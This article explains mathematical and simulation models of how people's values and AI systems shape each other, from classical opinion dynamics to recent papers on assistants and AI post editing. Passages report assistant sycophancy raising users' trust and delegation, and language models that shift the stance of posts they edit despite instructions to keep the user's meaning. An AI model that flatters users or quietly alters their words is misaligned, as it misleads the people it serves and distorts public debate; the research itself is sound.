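# Mathematical and simulation models of how human and AI values change each other

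## What these models describe and the terms they use

Models of human–AI value change describe how people and AI systems influence each other. People's opinions shape the text, ratings and clicks that companies use to train AI systems, and the systems then influence people's opinions. Researchers write each direction of influence as a rule and apply the rules repeatedly to see how opinions change. Opinions may settle, split into camps, stop responding to evidence, or keep moving in one direction. The rules come from two older lines of research. Opinion dynamics, a field that includes sociologists, mathematicians and physicists, studies how people change one another's views. Research on recommender systems, which pick songs, products or posts for users, studies software that learns from the same people whose choices it influences.

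The cycle has four steps. Suppose people argue online about whether adult children who live with their parents should pay them rent. A company collects their posts along with a great deal of other text, trains a language model on the collection, and releases the model as a chat assistant. Some of the people who ask it about rent move a little towards its answer. Their next posts reflect that shift and become part of the next collection, and the cycle starts again. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, call this the human–AI feedback loop and also trace it in music and film services, where the items on offer depend on earlier purchases, which depended on earlier offers.

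*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) defines an opinion as a subjective view, in contrast to a statement that is true or false whatever anyone thinks. According to the paper, modellers often formalise values and social norms in much the same way, typically as a number per person. The same equation can therefore describe a view on rent, a taste for jazz or an estimate of next year's harvest, although only the harvest question has a correct answer. Some of the best-known models were first built for factual beliefs, and applying them to values adds an assumption.

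### What a model has to specify

A model needs a state: whose position it tracks, and on what scale. Let x be a person's position on the rent question, from 0 (never pay) to 1 (always pay), and y the position that the assistant's answers express. It also needs two update rules, formulas that give the next state from the present one. The simplest pair is

x(t+1) = x(t) + a·[y(t) − x(t)]

y(t+1) = y(t) + r·[x(t) − y(t)]

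The influence weight a is the share of the gap between the person's value and the AI's that the person closes in one step, and the retraining rate r is the share that the AI closes. If the person starts at 0.2 and the AI at 0.8, with a = 0.1 and r = 0.5, one step moves the person to 0.26 and the AI to 0.5.

A person may consult an assistant daily while the company retrains it twice a year, so a and r can refer to time steps of very different lengths. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that researchers have no information on how often platforms retrain their recommenders.

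Finally, a model may include an outside force, which influences people or the AI but doesn't come from the loop. Examples include new evidence and a company's decision to tune its assistant towards a fixed position. Several disagreements between models arise because only some of them include such a force.

### Fixed points, stability, drift and lock-in

Suppose a person with influence weight 0.2 listens to a source that always stands at 0.5. The update rule reduces to one line:

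x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + 0.1

Someone who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.82, then 0.756, then 0.705. The state 0.5 is a fixed point, meaning that the rule leaves it unchanged. It is also stable, meaning that nearby states move towards it. The distance to 0.5 shrinks by a fifth at every step.

If the rule is instead x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) − 0.05, the fixed point is still 0.5, but a person who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.61, 0.621 and 0.633, and their distance from 0.5 grows by 10% at each step. A person who starts at 0.4 moves away in the other direction, so this fixed point is unstable. In general, the fixed point of x(t+1) = m·x(t) + b is b/(1 − m), and it is stable when m lies between −1 and 1. If m is 1 and b is 0.01, there is no fixed point, and the position rises by 0.01 at every step.

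Drift means a sustained movement of this kind, and runaway drift is drift that nothing in the model's rules stops. Positions cannot go past the end of a scale that ends at 1, so modellers often add a limit. The population then collects at the edge, and the added limit determines where it stops.

Lock-in differs from stability because it concerns how a position responds to evidence about the world. If new evidence moves the source from 0.5 to 0.1, a person who keeps closing a fifth of the gap follows it, moving to 0.42, then 0.356, and on towards 0.1. A person who disregards any view more than 0.3 from their own stays at 0.5 indefinitely. Both were at the same fixed point before the evidence changed, but only the second is locked in.

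### From recommender systems to "coevolution"

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, is one of the first mathematical treatments of the loop. In it, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues modelled a single user's interest in each item with the recursion above and proved that the unstable case, in which interest grows without bound, occurs when the multiplier has an absolute value greater than 1. They also proved that, with random noise and endless exposure to the item, interest will at some time be arbitrarily far from where it started if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level.

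Jiang and colleagues simulate how a recommender affects a user's interests. At every step it offers five items. A click shifts the user's interest in an item by a small amount particular to that item, and a refusal shifts it by the same amount the other way. With four of the five recommendation methods, both the offers and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that the user's reactions reinforced most. The fifth method, which offered items at random, also led to extremes, but slowly. Their remedy is to keep adding new items fast enough that no item has to be offered indefinitely. The model covers only one user's tastes and does not include influence from other people. It also assumes that exposure is self-reinforcing, and Jiang and colleagues concede that designers typically do not know how a real user's interests change.

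Pedreschi and colleagues widened the subject from recommenders to AI in general, including generative models, and called for a field devoted to the loop. Their paper circulated from 2023 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. One of their examples is a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Each day the program sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime, the officers find crime where they are sent, and their reports become the next day's data. In the long run the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical record. Ensign and colleagues could correct the error by making the program less likely to send officers back to a district as reports came in from it.

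Pedreschi and colleagues criticize the evidence behind such work because typical datasets record what users chose but not what the platform had just recommended. Researchers can therefore use the data to check a theory they already hold, but not to observe the feedback loop as it happens. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that results often contradict one another because research groups use different datasets and methods. Both works call for measurements at every retraining.

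### Three classical rules of opinion change

Recommender models usually leave out how people influence each other. Opinion dynamics models describe that influence, and three of their rules often appear in models that include an AI. The choice of rule can change the forecast considerably.

**Averaging.** The statistician Morris DeGroot published the general form in 1974, extending a rule that the psychologist John French had proposed in 1956. DeGroot had experts in mind who pool their probability estimates, so this began as a model of factual belief. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they hear:

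xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t)

Here cᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j, and each person's shares, including the share for their own opinion, add up to 1. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives an example with three people in a row. The middle person hears both neighbours, the outer two hear only the middle one, and everyone gives equal weight to their own opinion and each opinion they hear. If they start at 0, 0.7 and 0.7, their opinions are 0.35, 0.47 and 0.70 after one step and 0.41, 0.51 and 0.58 after two, and all three eventually agree on 0.5. This is higher than the plain mean of the starting opinions, 0.47, because the middle person's starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the result and each neighbour's has a weight of 2/7.

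The rule predicts consensus under very weak conditions. People will come to agree as long as everyone gives some weight to their own view and at least one person's opinion can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. The social psychologist Robert Abelson saw this as a problem in 1964 because real communities stay divided, and he wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a model that produces lasting division.

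**Averaging with an anchor.** Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen gave one answer in 1990. Each person returns at every step to the opinion they started with, and gives it a weight s, their stubbornness:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ)·Σⱼ cᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t)

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, report an example with opinions on a scale up to 100. Four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, with stubbornness 0.22, 0.215, 1 and 0.286. They end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without the anchors but with the same attention shares, all four would end at 75, because the third person listens to nobody else. Under this rule, disagreement lasts unless the anchored people agreed from the start.

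Under plain averaging, a one-off push that shifts everyone by 0.1 permanently shifts the eventual consensus by 0.1. If everyone has some stubbornness, the anchor makes the effect of the push die away, and the old pattern returns. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that experiments with small and medium-sized groups support Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, whereas many published opinion models have never been tested this way.

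In **bounded confidence** models, people are influenced only by opinions close to their own. Two groups developed this idea independently around 2000, according to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007). In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000), two random people meet. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold d, each moves toward the other by a fraction a of the difference; otherwise they don't discuss the topic and neither changes. With d = 0.2 and a = 0.5, people at 0.40 and 0.54 both move to 0.47, while people at 0.40 and 0.70 stay where they are. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, everyone updates at once, each to the unweighted average of all opinions within the threshold of their own.

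These models predict that opinions form separate clusters, whose number depends on the threshold. Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 opinions with random starting values between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.01 left 38 distinct opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced consensus. Repeating the simulation 50 times at each of 40 thresholds gave the same broad pattern. For the pairwise version, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues found in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (2001) that the number of clusters is roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2d), where d is the threshold.

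The split starts with people at the extremes, who have neighbours on one side only and so move inward and bunch together. The bunches pull in people from the thinly populated stretches nearby until a gap wider than the threshold opens. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, such a gap never closes. In Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, by contrast, people keep influencing one another, and they still disagree because their anchors hold them apart.

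A few people with a higher threshold can merge the clusters. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 192 people with a threshold of 0.2 and eight with a threshold of 0.4. Two clusters formed and lasted for a while, but the eight kept talking to both, and after about 12,000 encounters everyone was in one cluster. When thresholds instead shrank as people gained experience, populations that would otherwise have agreed ended up divided.

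### Equations for averages and agent-based simulation

A modeller can apply such rules by writing an equation for the population's average position or its distribution of opinions. Alternatively, an agent-based model simulates each individual and records how the group behaves. In simulated societies of language models, a prompted language model replaces the formula for each person.

Weisbuch and colleagues did both for the pairwise rule. When the threshold is small, the density ρ of people at each opinion x obeys

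∂ρ/∂t = −(d³/2)·a(1 − a)·∂²(ρ²)/∂x²

Apart from the square on ρ, this resembles the equation for heat spreading through a metal bar, but with the sign reversed, so bumps sharpen instead of flattening. Slightly popular opinions gain followers, and the opinions between them lose followers. The equation no longer holds for larger thresholds, so they simulated populations of 1,000 or 2,000 people. Because chance decides some outcomes, they ran the simulation 250 times per setting and counted the clusters.

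Equations for the average alone can miss an event as important as the population splitting in two. In the pairwise rule, two people always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the population's mean stays the same whether everyone agrees or the population splits. Any model with a single x for "people" has this limitation. Simulations avoid it, but Pedreschi and colleagues point out that they need heavy assumptions, and that fixing the parameters in advance can rule out the surprises one would want a simulation to reveal.

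### Notation

The papers use some of the same letters for different quantities. Weisbuch and colleagues use μ for the share of a gap that a person closes, while Jiang and colleagues use it for a user's interest in an item. Hegselmann and Krause use ε for the threshold of listening, and Jiang and colleagues use it for the amount of randomness in recommendations. Proskurnikov and Tempo count time steps with k, which sets the rate of growth in Jiang and colleagues' recursion.

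Social learning means adopting a view from other people or from an AI. Uptake is the measured degree to which people adopt an AI's opinions, words or judgements. Performative prediction is the theory of models that, once deployed, change the data developers later train them on. The stable signal is the part of human data that does not depend on the deployed model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Letters in other works |
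|---|---|---|
| xᵢ(t) | Position of person i at step t | μₜ for interest (Jiang and colleagues) |
| y(t) | Position of the AI at step t | θₜ for the recommender's internal model (Jiang and colleagues) |
| a | Influence weight: share of the gap to the AI, or to another person in the pairwise rule, that a person closes in one step | μ (Weisbuch and colleagues) |
| r | Retraining rate: share of the gap to people's position that the AI closes in one step | |
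| s | Stubbornness: weight on one's original opinion at every step | g (Hegselmann and Krause); 1 − λ (Proskurnikov and Tempo) |
| cᵢⱼ | Share of attention that person i gives to person j | a (Hegselmann and Krause); w (Proskurnikov and Tempo) |
| d | Largest difference of opinion at which people still listen | ε (Hegselmann and Krause) |
| w | Weight on independent learning, through one's own contact with the world | |
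| k | Feedback strength: how strongly the deployed model's output moves the next round of human data | |

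## Equations for a person and an assistant that learn from each other

When a person and an AI do nothing except close part of the gap between them, they always end up agreeing, at a point that depends only on where they started and how fast each moves. The pair from the rent example, starting at 0.2 and 0.8 with a = 0.1 and r = 0.5, settles at 0.3, and nothing in the rules makes 0.3 better or worse than any other value. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), published in July 2026 by three researchers at Google DeepMind, adds a changing world in which some values work better than others. It models a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values from past interaction. The model thus gives values and social norms something like a correct answer, and much of what it predicts follows from that choice.

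### The update rules

Each user has a position x, and their assistant keeps an estimate y of that position. In this model y therefore stands for the assistant's picture of one particular user, and not for a single AI's opinion that everybody hears. The environment e is the set of values that would serve the user best under current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues have in mind slow changes such as an ageing population or the move from farming to industry, and sudden ones such as a technological breakthrough. For one user without friends, the rules are

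x(t+1) = x(t) + a·[y(t) − x(t)] + w·[e(t) − x(t)]

y(t+1) = y(t) + r·[x(t) − y(t)]

The assistant's estimate is a running average of the user's past positions. With r = 0.1, the user's latest position has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. The user moves towards this average with weight a and, through independent learning, towards the environment with weight w. The full model adds small random changes and a pull towards the average position of the user's friends with weight q.

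The paper calls *a* the "alignment strength", though a footnote acknowledges that this may not be standard usage. In the equations, *a* sets only the strength of the pull on the user. The assistant carries out each request faithfully whatever the value of *a*, so the results are about influence and have little bearing on whether an assistant should do what people ask.

### The steady lag

Suppose the environment moves in one direction at a constant speed v. After a while the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant covers r·(x − y) per step, which must equal v, so

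x − y = v/r

The user gains w·(e − x) per step from the environment and loses a·(x − y) to the assistant, and the difference must also equal v. Replacing x − y with v/r gives

w·(e − x) = v + a·v/r

e − x = v·(a + r)/(r·w)

The last line can also be written as (v/w)·(1 + a/r). The first factor is how far behind the user would be without any AI influence, and the assistant multiplies it by 1 + a/r. The paper's default values are r = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a speed of 0.002 per step, which give these distances:

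| Influence weight a | User's lag behind the environment | Assistant's lag behind the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The assistant is always 0.02 behind its user, however strongly it influences them. In an environment that does not change, v is zero and so is every lag. The assistant's estimate catches up with the user and the term a·(y − x) becomes zero. With this kind of assistant, the user ends up where they would have without one, but later.

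In the simulations, the environment moves 0.002 per step in a new random direction each time, instead of moving steadily in one direction. Tomašev and colleagues treat the constant-speed lag as a lower bound, which is right if random jolts are added to a steady trend. But a pure random walk has no trend, and much of its movement cancels out. The same two rules then give a typical (root-mean-square) lag of about 0.006 without AI influence and 0.015 at a = 0.5. The assistant still increases the lag, but by a factor of 2.3 instead of 6.

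### Recovery after a shock

The simulations follow 1,000 user–assistant pairs for 10,000 steps. Each user has 60 value dimensions, 40 that the whole society shares and 20 that matter only within their group, and between 1 and 20 ties in a random social network. To study sudden change, Tomašev and colleagues moved the shared environment by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until the population's average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer when a was high, and longest when a was above 0.25 and r was below 0.1, a combination in which a strong pull comes from an out-of-date estimate.

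The equations show how slow this can get. After a shock, the slowest part of the user's error shrinks at every step by a share m, the smaller solution of

m² − (a + r + w)·m + r·w = 0

At the default r and w, the error halves in about 14 steps without AI influence, 31 steps at a = 0.1 and 89 steps at a = 0.5. If all the weights are positive, m is positive too, and an appendix proves that every disturbance eventually dies out in any network of mutual ties.

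This affects how to read the paper's main warning, about "value lock-in". In one simulation, an extreme shock of 1.5 hit at step 30 and the run ended at step 150. Users with a = 0.1 recovered quickly, and the paper describes those with a = 0.5 as trapped in a persistent state. With the equations at their default settings, users with a = 0.5 still have 37% of the distance to cover when the run ends, compared with 6% for those with a = 0.1, and both figures keep falling afterwards. Lock-in in the strict sense, where a position stops responding to the new conditions, requires an assistant that has stopped learning. If r is 0 and the environment jumps from 0 to 1, a user with a = 0.5 and w = 0.05 moves to 0.09 and stays there.

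The difference may matter little to someone living through the change. If a step is a week, 89 steps take more than a year and a half, and if shocks are frequent, the next one may arrive before people have recovered.

### The trust trap

Users in the model also hand tasks to their assistants. The probability of doing so depends on how well the assistant's estimate matches the user's own position:

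P = exp(−5·(x − y)²)

Utility, the model's measure of how well someone is doing, is exp(−2·d²), where d is the distance to e from the user's position when the user acts for themselves, or from the assistant's estimate when the assistant acts. The values 5 and 2 are the paper's defaults.

The steady gap between user and assistant is v/r at every level of a, so users delegate 99.8% of their tasks regardless of a. But utility falls from 0.993 without AI influence to 0.980 at a = 0.1 and 0.874 at a = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. People judge the assistant by whether it agrees with them, and it does because both are behind.

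They prove that, in a steadily moving environment, total error rises as a increases, so the best value of a is as close to zero as possible. The proof is sound, but the result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The assistant contributes no knowledge or skill, and its estimate always lags behind the user's position, so neither listening to it nor delegating to it can help. They acknowledge that people might accept a worse match in exchange for a more capable assistant, and suggest adding capability to the formula for P. The model would have a trade-off to study if the assistant also made people better at something.

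The model represents sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with users regardless of accuracy, as a number z between 0 and 1. A higher z makes users notice less of the mismatch, so the 5 in the formula becomes 5·(1 − z). With a gap of 0.5 between user and assistant, the user delegates 29% of tasks when z = 0 and 78% when z = 0.8.

The paper's discussion describes a loop in which agreement builds trust, trust increases use, and use increases influence. A general version of the equations lets influence depend on use, but the version that Tomašev and colleagues analyse and simulate keeps influence constant, so a user who has given up the assistant would still be fully influenced by it. If influence did depend on use, users who noticed a large mismatch would escape the assistant's influence sooner, and sycophancy would do more harm than it does in the current model.

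### Groups, hubs and institutions

The social term can erase differences between groups. Suppose the values +1 and −1 suit two groups best, and the groups influence each other with weight q. In an unchanging environment, the assistants catch up with their users and drop out of the equations. The groups then settle at +w/(w + 2q) and −w/(w + 2q). With q = w = 0.05, they end at +0.33 and −0.33. As q grows, both approach 0, which is one unit from the value that suits each group best. Tomašev and colleagues call this normative mode collapse, and it is a stable fixed point. The formula does not contain a, so the same collapse would happen in a society without AI.

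The outcome also depends on who influences whom. When simulated users dropped their ties every ten steps and reconnected to the ten people with the most similar values, ten groups remained distinct. On a random network, they merged into one. If everyone shares the same environment, social ties have no effect on the population's average position, though they can reduce the random scatter around it.

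That result assumes mutual ties of equal strength, but in many real networks a few people, the hubs, have far more influence than others. An appendix derives that the population's lag then depends on each person's gap to their assistant, weighted by how central the person is. Giving 10% of people a stale assistant worsened the whole population's tracking by 10% in an ordinary random network, and by considerably more in a hub-dominated network where the hubs had the stale assistants. If the hubs made up 10% of people but held 40% of the total centrality, the formula would make the damage four times as large. The derivation assumes an environment at rest, where any assistant that keeps learning closes its gap, so in effect it describes hubs whose assistants no longer update.

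Institutions may follow people's values as well as shape them. To represent this, Tomašev and colleagues let the environment move at an outside speed v₀ and also towards the population's average position, with a weight g for the responsiveness of institutions. The environment's actual speed v is then v₀ minus g times the lag. Inserting the lag from above gives

v = v₀ − g·(v/w)·(1 + a/r)

v = v₀ / [1 + (g/w)·(1 + a/r)]

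With g = w = 0.05 and r = 0.1, society changes at half the outside speed when a is 0, a third when a is 0.1, and a seventh when a is 0.5. People wait for their assistants while institutions wait for people, which the paper calls double stagnation.

The slowdown would be hard to notice because it keeps the lag between people and institutions small. With v₀ = 0.002 and a = 0.5, the lag is only 0.034, compared with 0.24 when institutions keep changing without people. Someone who measured only the lag would conclude that society was adapting well.

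### When the assistant does more than remember

In the basic model, the assistant learns only from the user's past. Three extensions in the appendices change this, and two of them make the assistant's effect permanent.

Developers train assistants on principles of their own as well as on what users say. Let C be a fixed set of developer-defined values, such as a published constitution, and let the assistant move towards it with weight h while it also learns from the user with weight r. Its estimate then settles between the user's position and C, and the user feels a lasting pull towards C with strength

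A = a·h/(r + h)

If the environment doesn't change, the user's values settle at (w·e + A·C)/(w + A). If a, r and h are all 0.1 and w is 0.05, then A is 0.05 and the user's values settle halfway between those that suit them and the developer's. In the two-group example, with a neutral C at 0 and no social ties, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. This assistant does move people away from the values that suit them, and it can bring groups' values closer together even if the groups never meet.

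Tomašev and colleagues describe the effect as a steady pull, in contrast to the slowing in the basic model. That description fits an environment that does not change. If the environment keeps moving while C stays fixed, the user moves at only w/(w + A) of the environment's speed under the same equations, which is half in this example. The distance between them then grows with every step until the developer revises C. They suggest that a constitution that relies on judgement in context would work better in a changing environment than a list of rigid rules.

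Assistants may also learn from one another, through AI-generated training data or direct exchange. One simulation modeled two people who had no contact with each other, and whose assistants copied each other faster than they learned from their users. The assistants converged, but a permanent gap remained between each assistant and its user, so the pull between them never stopped.

The remaining extension lets the assistant filter what users learn about the world. If a share f of this information comes through the assistant and reflects its estimate of the users, independent learning falls from w to w·(1 − f) and the influence weight rises from a to a + f·w. At the defaults, the steady lag rises from 0.08 without filtering to 0.18 at f = 0.5 and 0.98 at f = 0.9. At f = 1, users have no contact with the environment and the lag grows without limit.

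### Loosening the pull while people adapt

The remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose is to let a vary. At each step it changes by

−η·a·(x − e)² + ρ·(a* − a)

Here a* is the normal level of the assistant's pull, ρ is the rate at which the pull returns to that level, and η sets how strongly the user's distance from the environment reduces the pull. With illustrative values of η = 0.5, ρ = 0.05 and a* = 0.8, the pull would fall from 0.8 towards 0.07 while the user stayed one unit away, and recover as they caught up.

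In their simulation of a shock, a constant *a* of 0.8 held the user near the old values, while the variable *a* let the user move away. But if the assistant kept learning slowly, its estimate stayed near the old values, and the user was pulled back toward them when *a* rose again. Raising *r* along with the user's error solved this. The paper warns that very fast updating could cause oscillation in practice.

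Raising r permanently has a similar effect. The assistant multiplies the lag by 1 + a/r, so it doubles the lag whether a and r are both 0.5 or both 0.1. Raising r also requires less information, because fast updating uses only the user's present view. Varying a requires the user's distance from the best values as well, which no assistant can measure directly. Tomašev and colleagues call their error signal a modelling abstraction that real systems would have to approximate with proxies.

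The choice of proxy for e could also do harm. If a developer used current majority opinion, the rule would classify every dissenter as someone who had fallen behind. Even the user's present view can't be observed directly. In *Constructive Alignment*, a theoretical paper on how AI systems shape preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that a system has to infer a person's preferences and beliefs from behaviour, feedback and language, and that asking can itself change what people prefer.

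### Is there a best set of values?

In the equations, users learn from the environment and the model also scores them against it, so resistance to change always counts as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish helpful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to earlier values might protect people when the change is harmful. The same equations could describe that case. A society drifting towards cruelty would show the same lag, but a high value of *a* would be desirable.

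Kanwal and Tran evaluate changes in a person's preferences without any outside target, so two people can end up with different values without either having failed. They divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and would limit how an AI system may change them. One limit is on accumulated conflict between these layers, as when someone works longer hours to support their family and the longer hours harm the family. Another is on regret, judged by the preferences the person holds at the end. A system could meet this limit by changing people until they approved of what it had done, so the limit depends on the separate limits on manipulation that Kanwal and Tran also call for. Their proposal is a sketch with no simulation, and it does not say how to measure these quantities.

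The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom both papers cite, argued that people form their core values early in life and that societies change as younger generations replace older ones. The simulated population has no births or deaths, and Tomašev and colleagues limit their claims to periods within a generation. If Inglehart is right, w is small for most adults, and much of the change in e reaches society through people the model leaves out.

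### Do assistants only look backwards?

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this part of the model. It generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event, such as a promotion, changed what a user preferred, and the user mentioned the event without stating the new preference. *HorizonBench* then asked AI models to pick the response that best suited the user now from five options, including one that matched the old preference.

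All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that had not, and when they were wrong they chose the outdated option more often than chance would predict. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models, so much of the difficulty lay in inferring the change. Memory software did not recover the lost accuracy. In *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), such software reduced excessive personalisation in some models and increased it in others.

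These results suggest that r is low when people don't announce that they have changed, and higher when they do. But the users were simulated, the researchers had filtered the questions for difficulty, and the preferences, such as a liking for Socratic discussion, are fairly different from moral or political values. The results also cover only the assistant's estimate, not whether an outdated estimate pulls the user back.

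Yao (2026) describes a worse case in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*. Yao argues that an assistant's earlier interpretations stay in the conversation and shape its later ones, so its replies come to depend more on the history and less on the current message, while the user finds the assistant increasingly understanding. In the equations, r would fall as the relationship lengthened, and a might rise. Yao also claims that this drift can slow but cannot reverse while the conversation continues, whereas in the basic DeepMind model the effects of a one-off shock fade as long as the assistant keeps learning. The paper supports its argument with an invented scene about a tired employee and has no data or equations, so the argument is best read as a testable hypothesis about r.

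An assistant's maker might also train it on users' choices instead of their beliefs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model produces several candidates, a user chooses one, the next model trains on the choices, and the user's taste moves towards the new model's average output. Suppose 60% of a model's pictures show cats and 40% show dogs, and people shown one of each pick the cat 60% of the time. With two random pictures per choice, 65% of the picks are cats, and after another round 69%, even before anyone's taste has shifted. The loop amplifies a preference, which a running average can only preserve. Wei and colleagues prove that an item with a large enough head start in both output and taste eventually takes over completely. If every round includes a large enough share of fixed outside data, the system instead reaches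 a single stable outcome from any starting point. That data has a role similar to the environment in the DeepMind model, and removing it turns a delay into permanent displacement.

The assumption that each person keeps one private assistant also matters. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), people choose among several shared assistants, and prefer those closer to their own politics and the one they used last. Each assistant then shifts in response to its users' feedback, while being pulled back towards a neutral baseline. With this choice, people can leave an assistant that has not kept up with changes in their values, but they may switch to one that flatters their politics.

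### Numbers that nobody has measured

Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions, but they do not derive their parameter values from those experiments. They also do not specify how long a step lasts. With w = 0.05, a person closes half the distance to a new environment in two weeks if a step is a day, and in more than a year if it is a month. The default a is twice the default w, so for a gap of the same size, an assistant moves a person twice as far per step as everything the person learns from their own contact with the world. Nobody has shown this to be true of any existing assistant.

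Li and colleagues ran a survey to make their simulated users realistic, and its results give some idea of how preferences move. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated everyday preferences and reported on new experiences they had planned. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences the person had linked to the event had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. These changes averaged 3.64 points. Most events had no such effect and the rest were followed by large changes, which looks quite unlike closing 5% of a gap at every step. The survey cannot be used to estimate w, because it did not measure which preferences would have suited people best, and some ratings would have changed anyway from one survey to the next.

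The steady lag, (v/w)·(1 + a/r), can be forecast from only two quantities, the lag people would have without AI (v/w) and the ratio of a to r. The ratio does not depend on the length of a step. If an assistant closes 10% of its gap to the user in a day and the user closes 1% of theirs to the assistant, the lag is a tenth longer than it would be without AI. If the assistant updates once a year and the user listens to it daily, the lag could be many times longer. Experiments on persuasion measure only a, usually over a single conversation, so a usable estimate of the ratio would require following the same people and their assistants for months and recording how fast each moves toward the other.

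## Equations for a network in which a biased AI edits what people say

An AI can influence opinions just by rewriting the messages people send each other. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered an AI tool for improving posts, and X has a button that makes the chatbot Grok explain other people's posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured how far language models shift the stance of the posts they edit, then calculated how such shifts would affect a social network. The editing AI has its own bias, whereas the assistants in the DeepMind model only store their users' past opinions.

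### How far editing shifts a post

The researchers gave nine language models, from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. In one task the models improved real tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. In the other they drafted posts from one-sentence arguments on subjects such as gun control and nuclear energy. The researchers instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

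Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by averaging the scores of five classifiers per topic, weighted by their accuracy. Each classifier turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the average embedding of human texts labelled "in favour" and of those labelled "against". Together, the classifiers sorted 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments correctly. The bias is the score after editing minus the score before, averaged over a balanced sample of up to 200 texts from each side.

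The score reflects how clearly a classifier recognises a stance, so better writing alone could change it. But clearer writing would raise the scores of supporters' posts and lower those of opponents' posts, and in a balanced sample the two effects would roughly cancel. As a further check, the researchers told one model to hold conservative views, and its bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as they worded the instruction more strongly.

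That model, Gemma 3 12B, moved tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, including both Clinton and Trump. The other models behaved similarly, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no statistically significant bias. In one example, a Llama model rewrote a feminist's wry remark as a proud declaration, and the text's score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

These averages leave out edits that ended up on the opposite side of the issue, because users would be unlikely to publish them. Such reversals were common. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the tweets against feminism into posts that the classifiers counted as in favour, but only 0.4% of the tweets in favour into posts counted as against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. A Ministral model turned a tweet that mocked alarm about melting ice, with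 a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, into an earnest appeal for climate action. Others may be classifier errors, since the classifiers were only 82% accurate on feminism.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked models for a statement on each topic and scored it the same way. A model's stated opinion was a weak guide to how it would edit what other people write. Across combinations of model and topic, the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. On atheism, the models made favourable statements but edited tweets against it.

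### The extra neighbour

The network model starts from Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, in which people average what they hear but stay partly attached to their original opinion. The change is that people now respond to the edited version of what others say:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ)·Σⱼ cᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ(t))

Here f turns the position a person holds into the position that readers perceive. For the mathematical analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that it has the form

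f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where m is the share of the original position that survives editing, and ν is the AI's neutral point, the one position that it leaves unchanged. If m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, a post at 0.4 reads as 0.44 and a post at 0.8 stays at 0.8. Inserting f into the rule gives

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ·xᵢ(0) + m·(1 − sᵢ)·Σⱼ cᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t) + (1 − m)·(1 − sᵢ)·ν

The three weights add up to 1. With s = 0.3 and m = 0.9, people give 30% of the weight to their original opinion, 63% to their contacts' real opinions and 7% to ν. The last term has the same effect as an extra contact whose opinion is always ν, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor". People are exposed to its opinion whenever they read edited posts, without having chosen to follow it.

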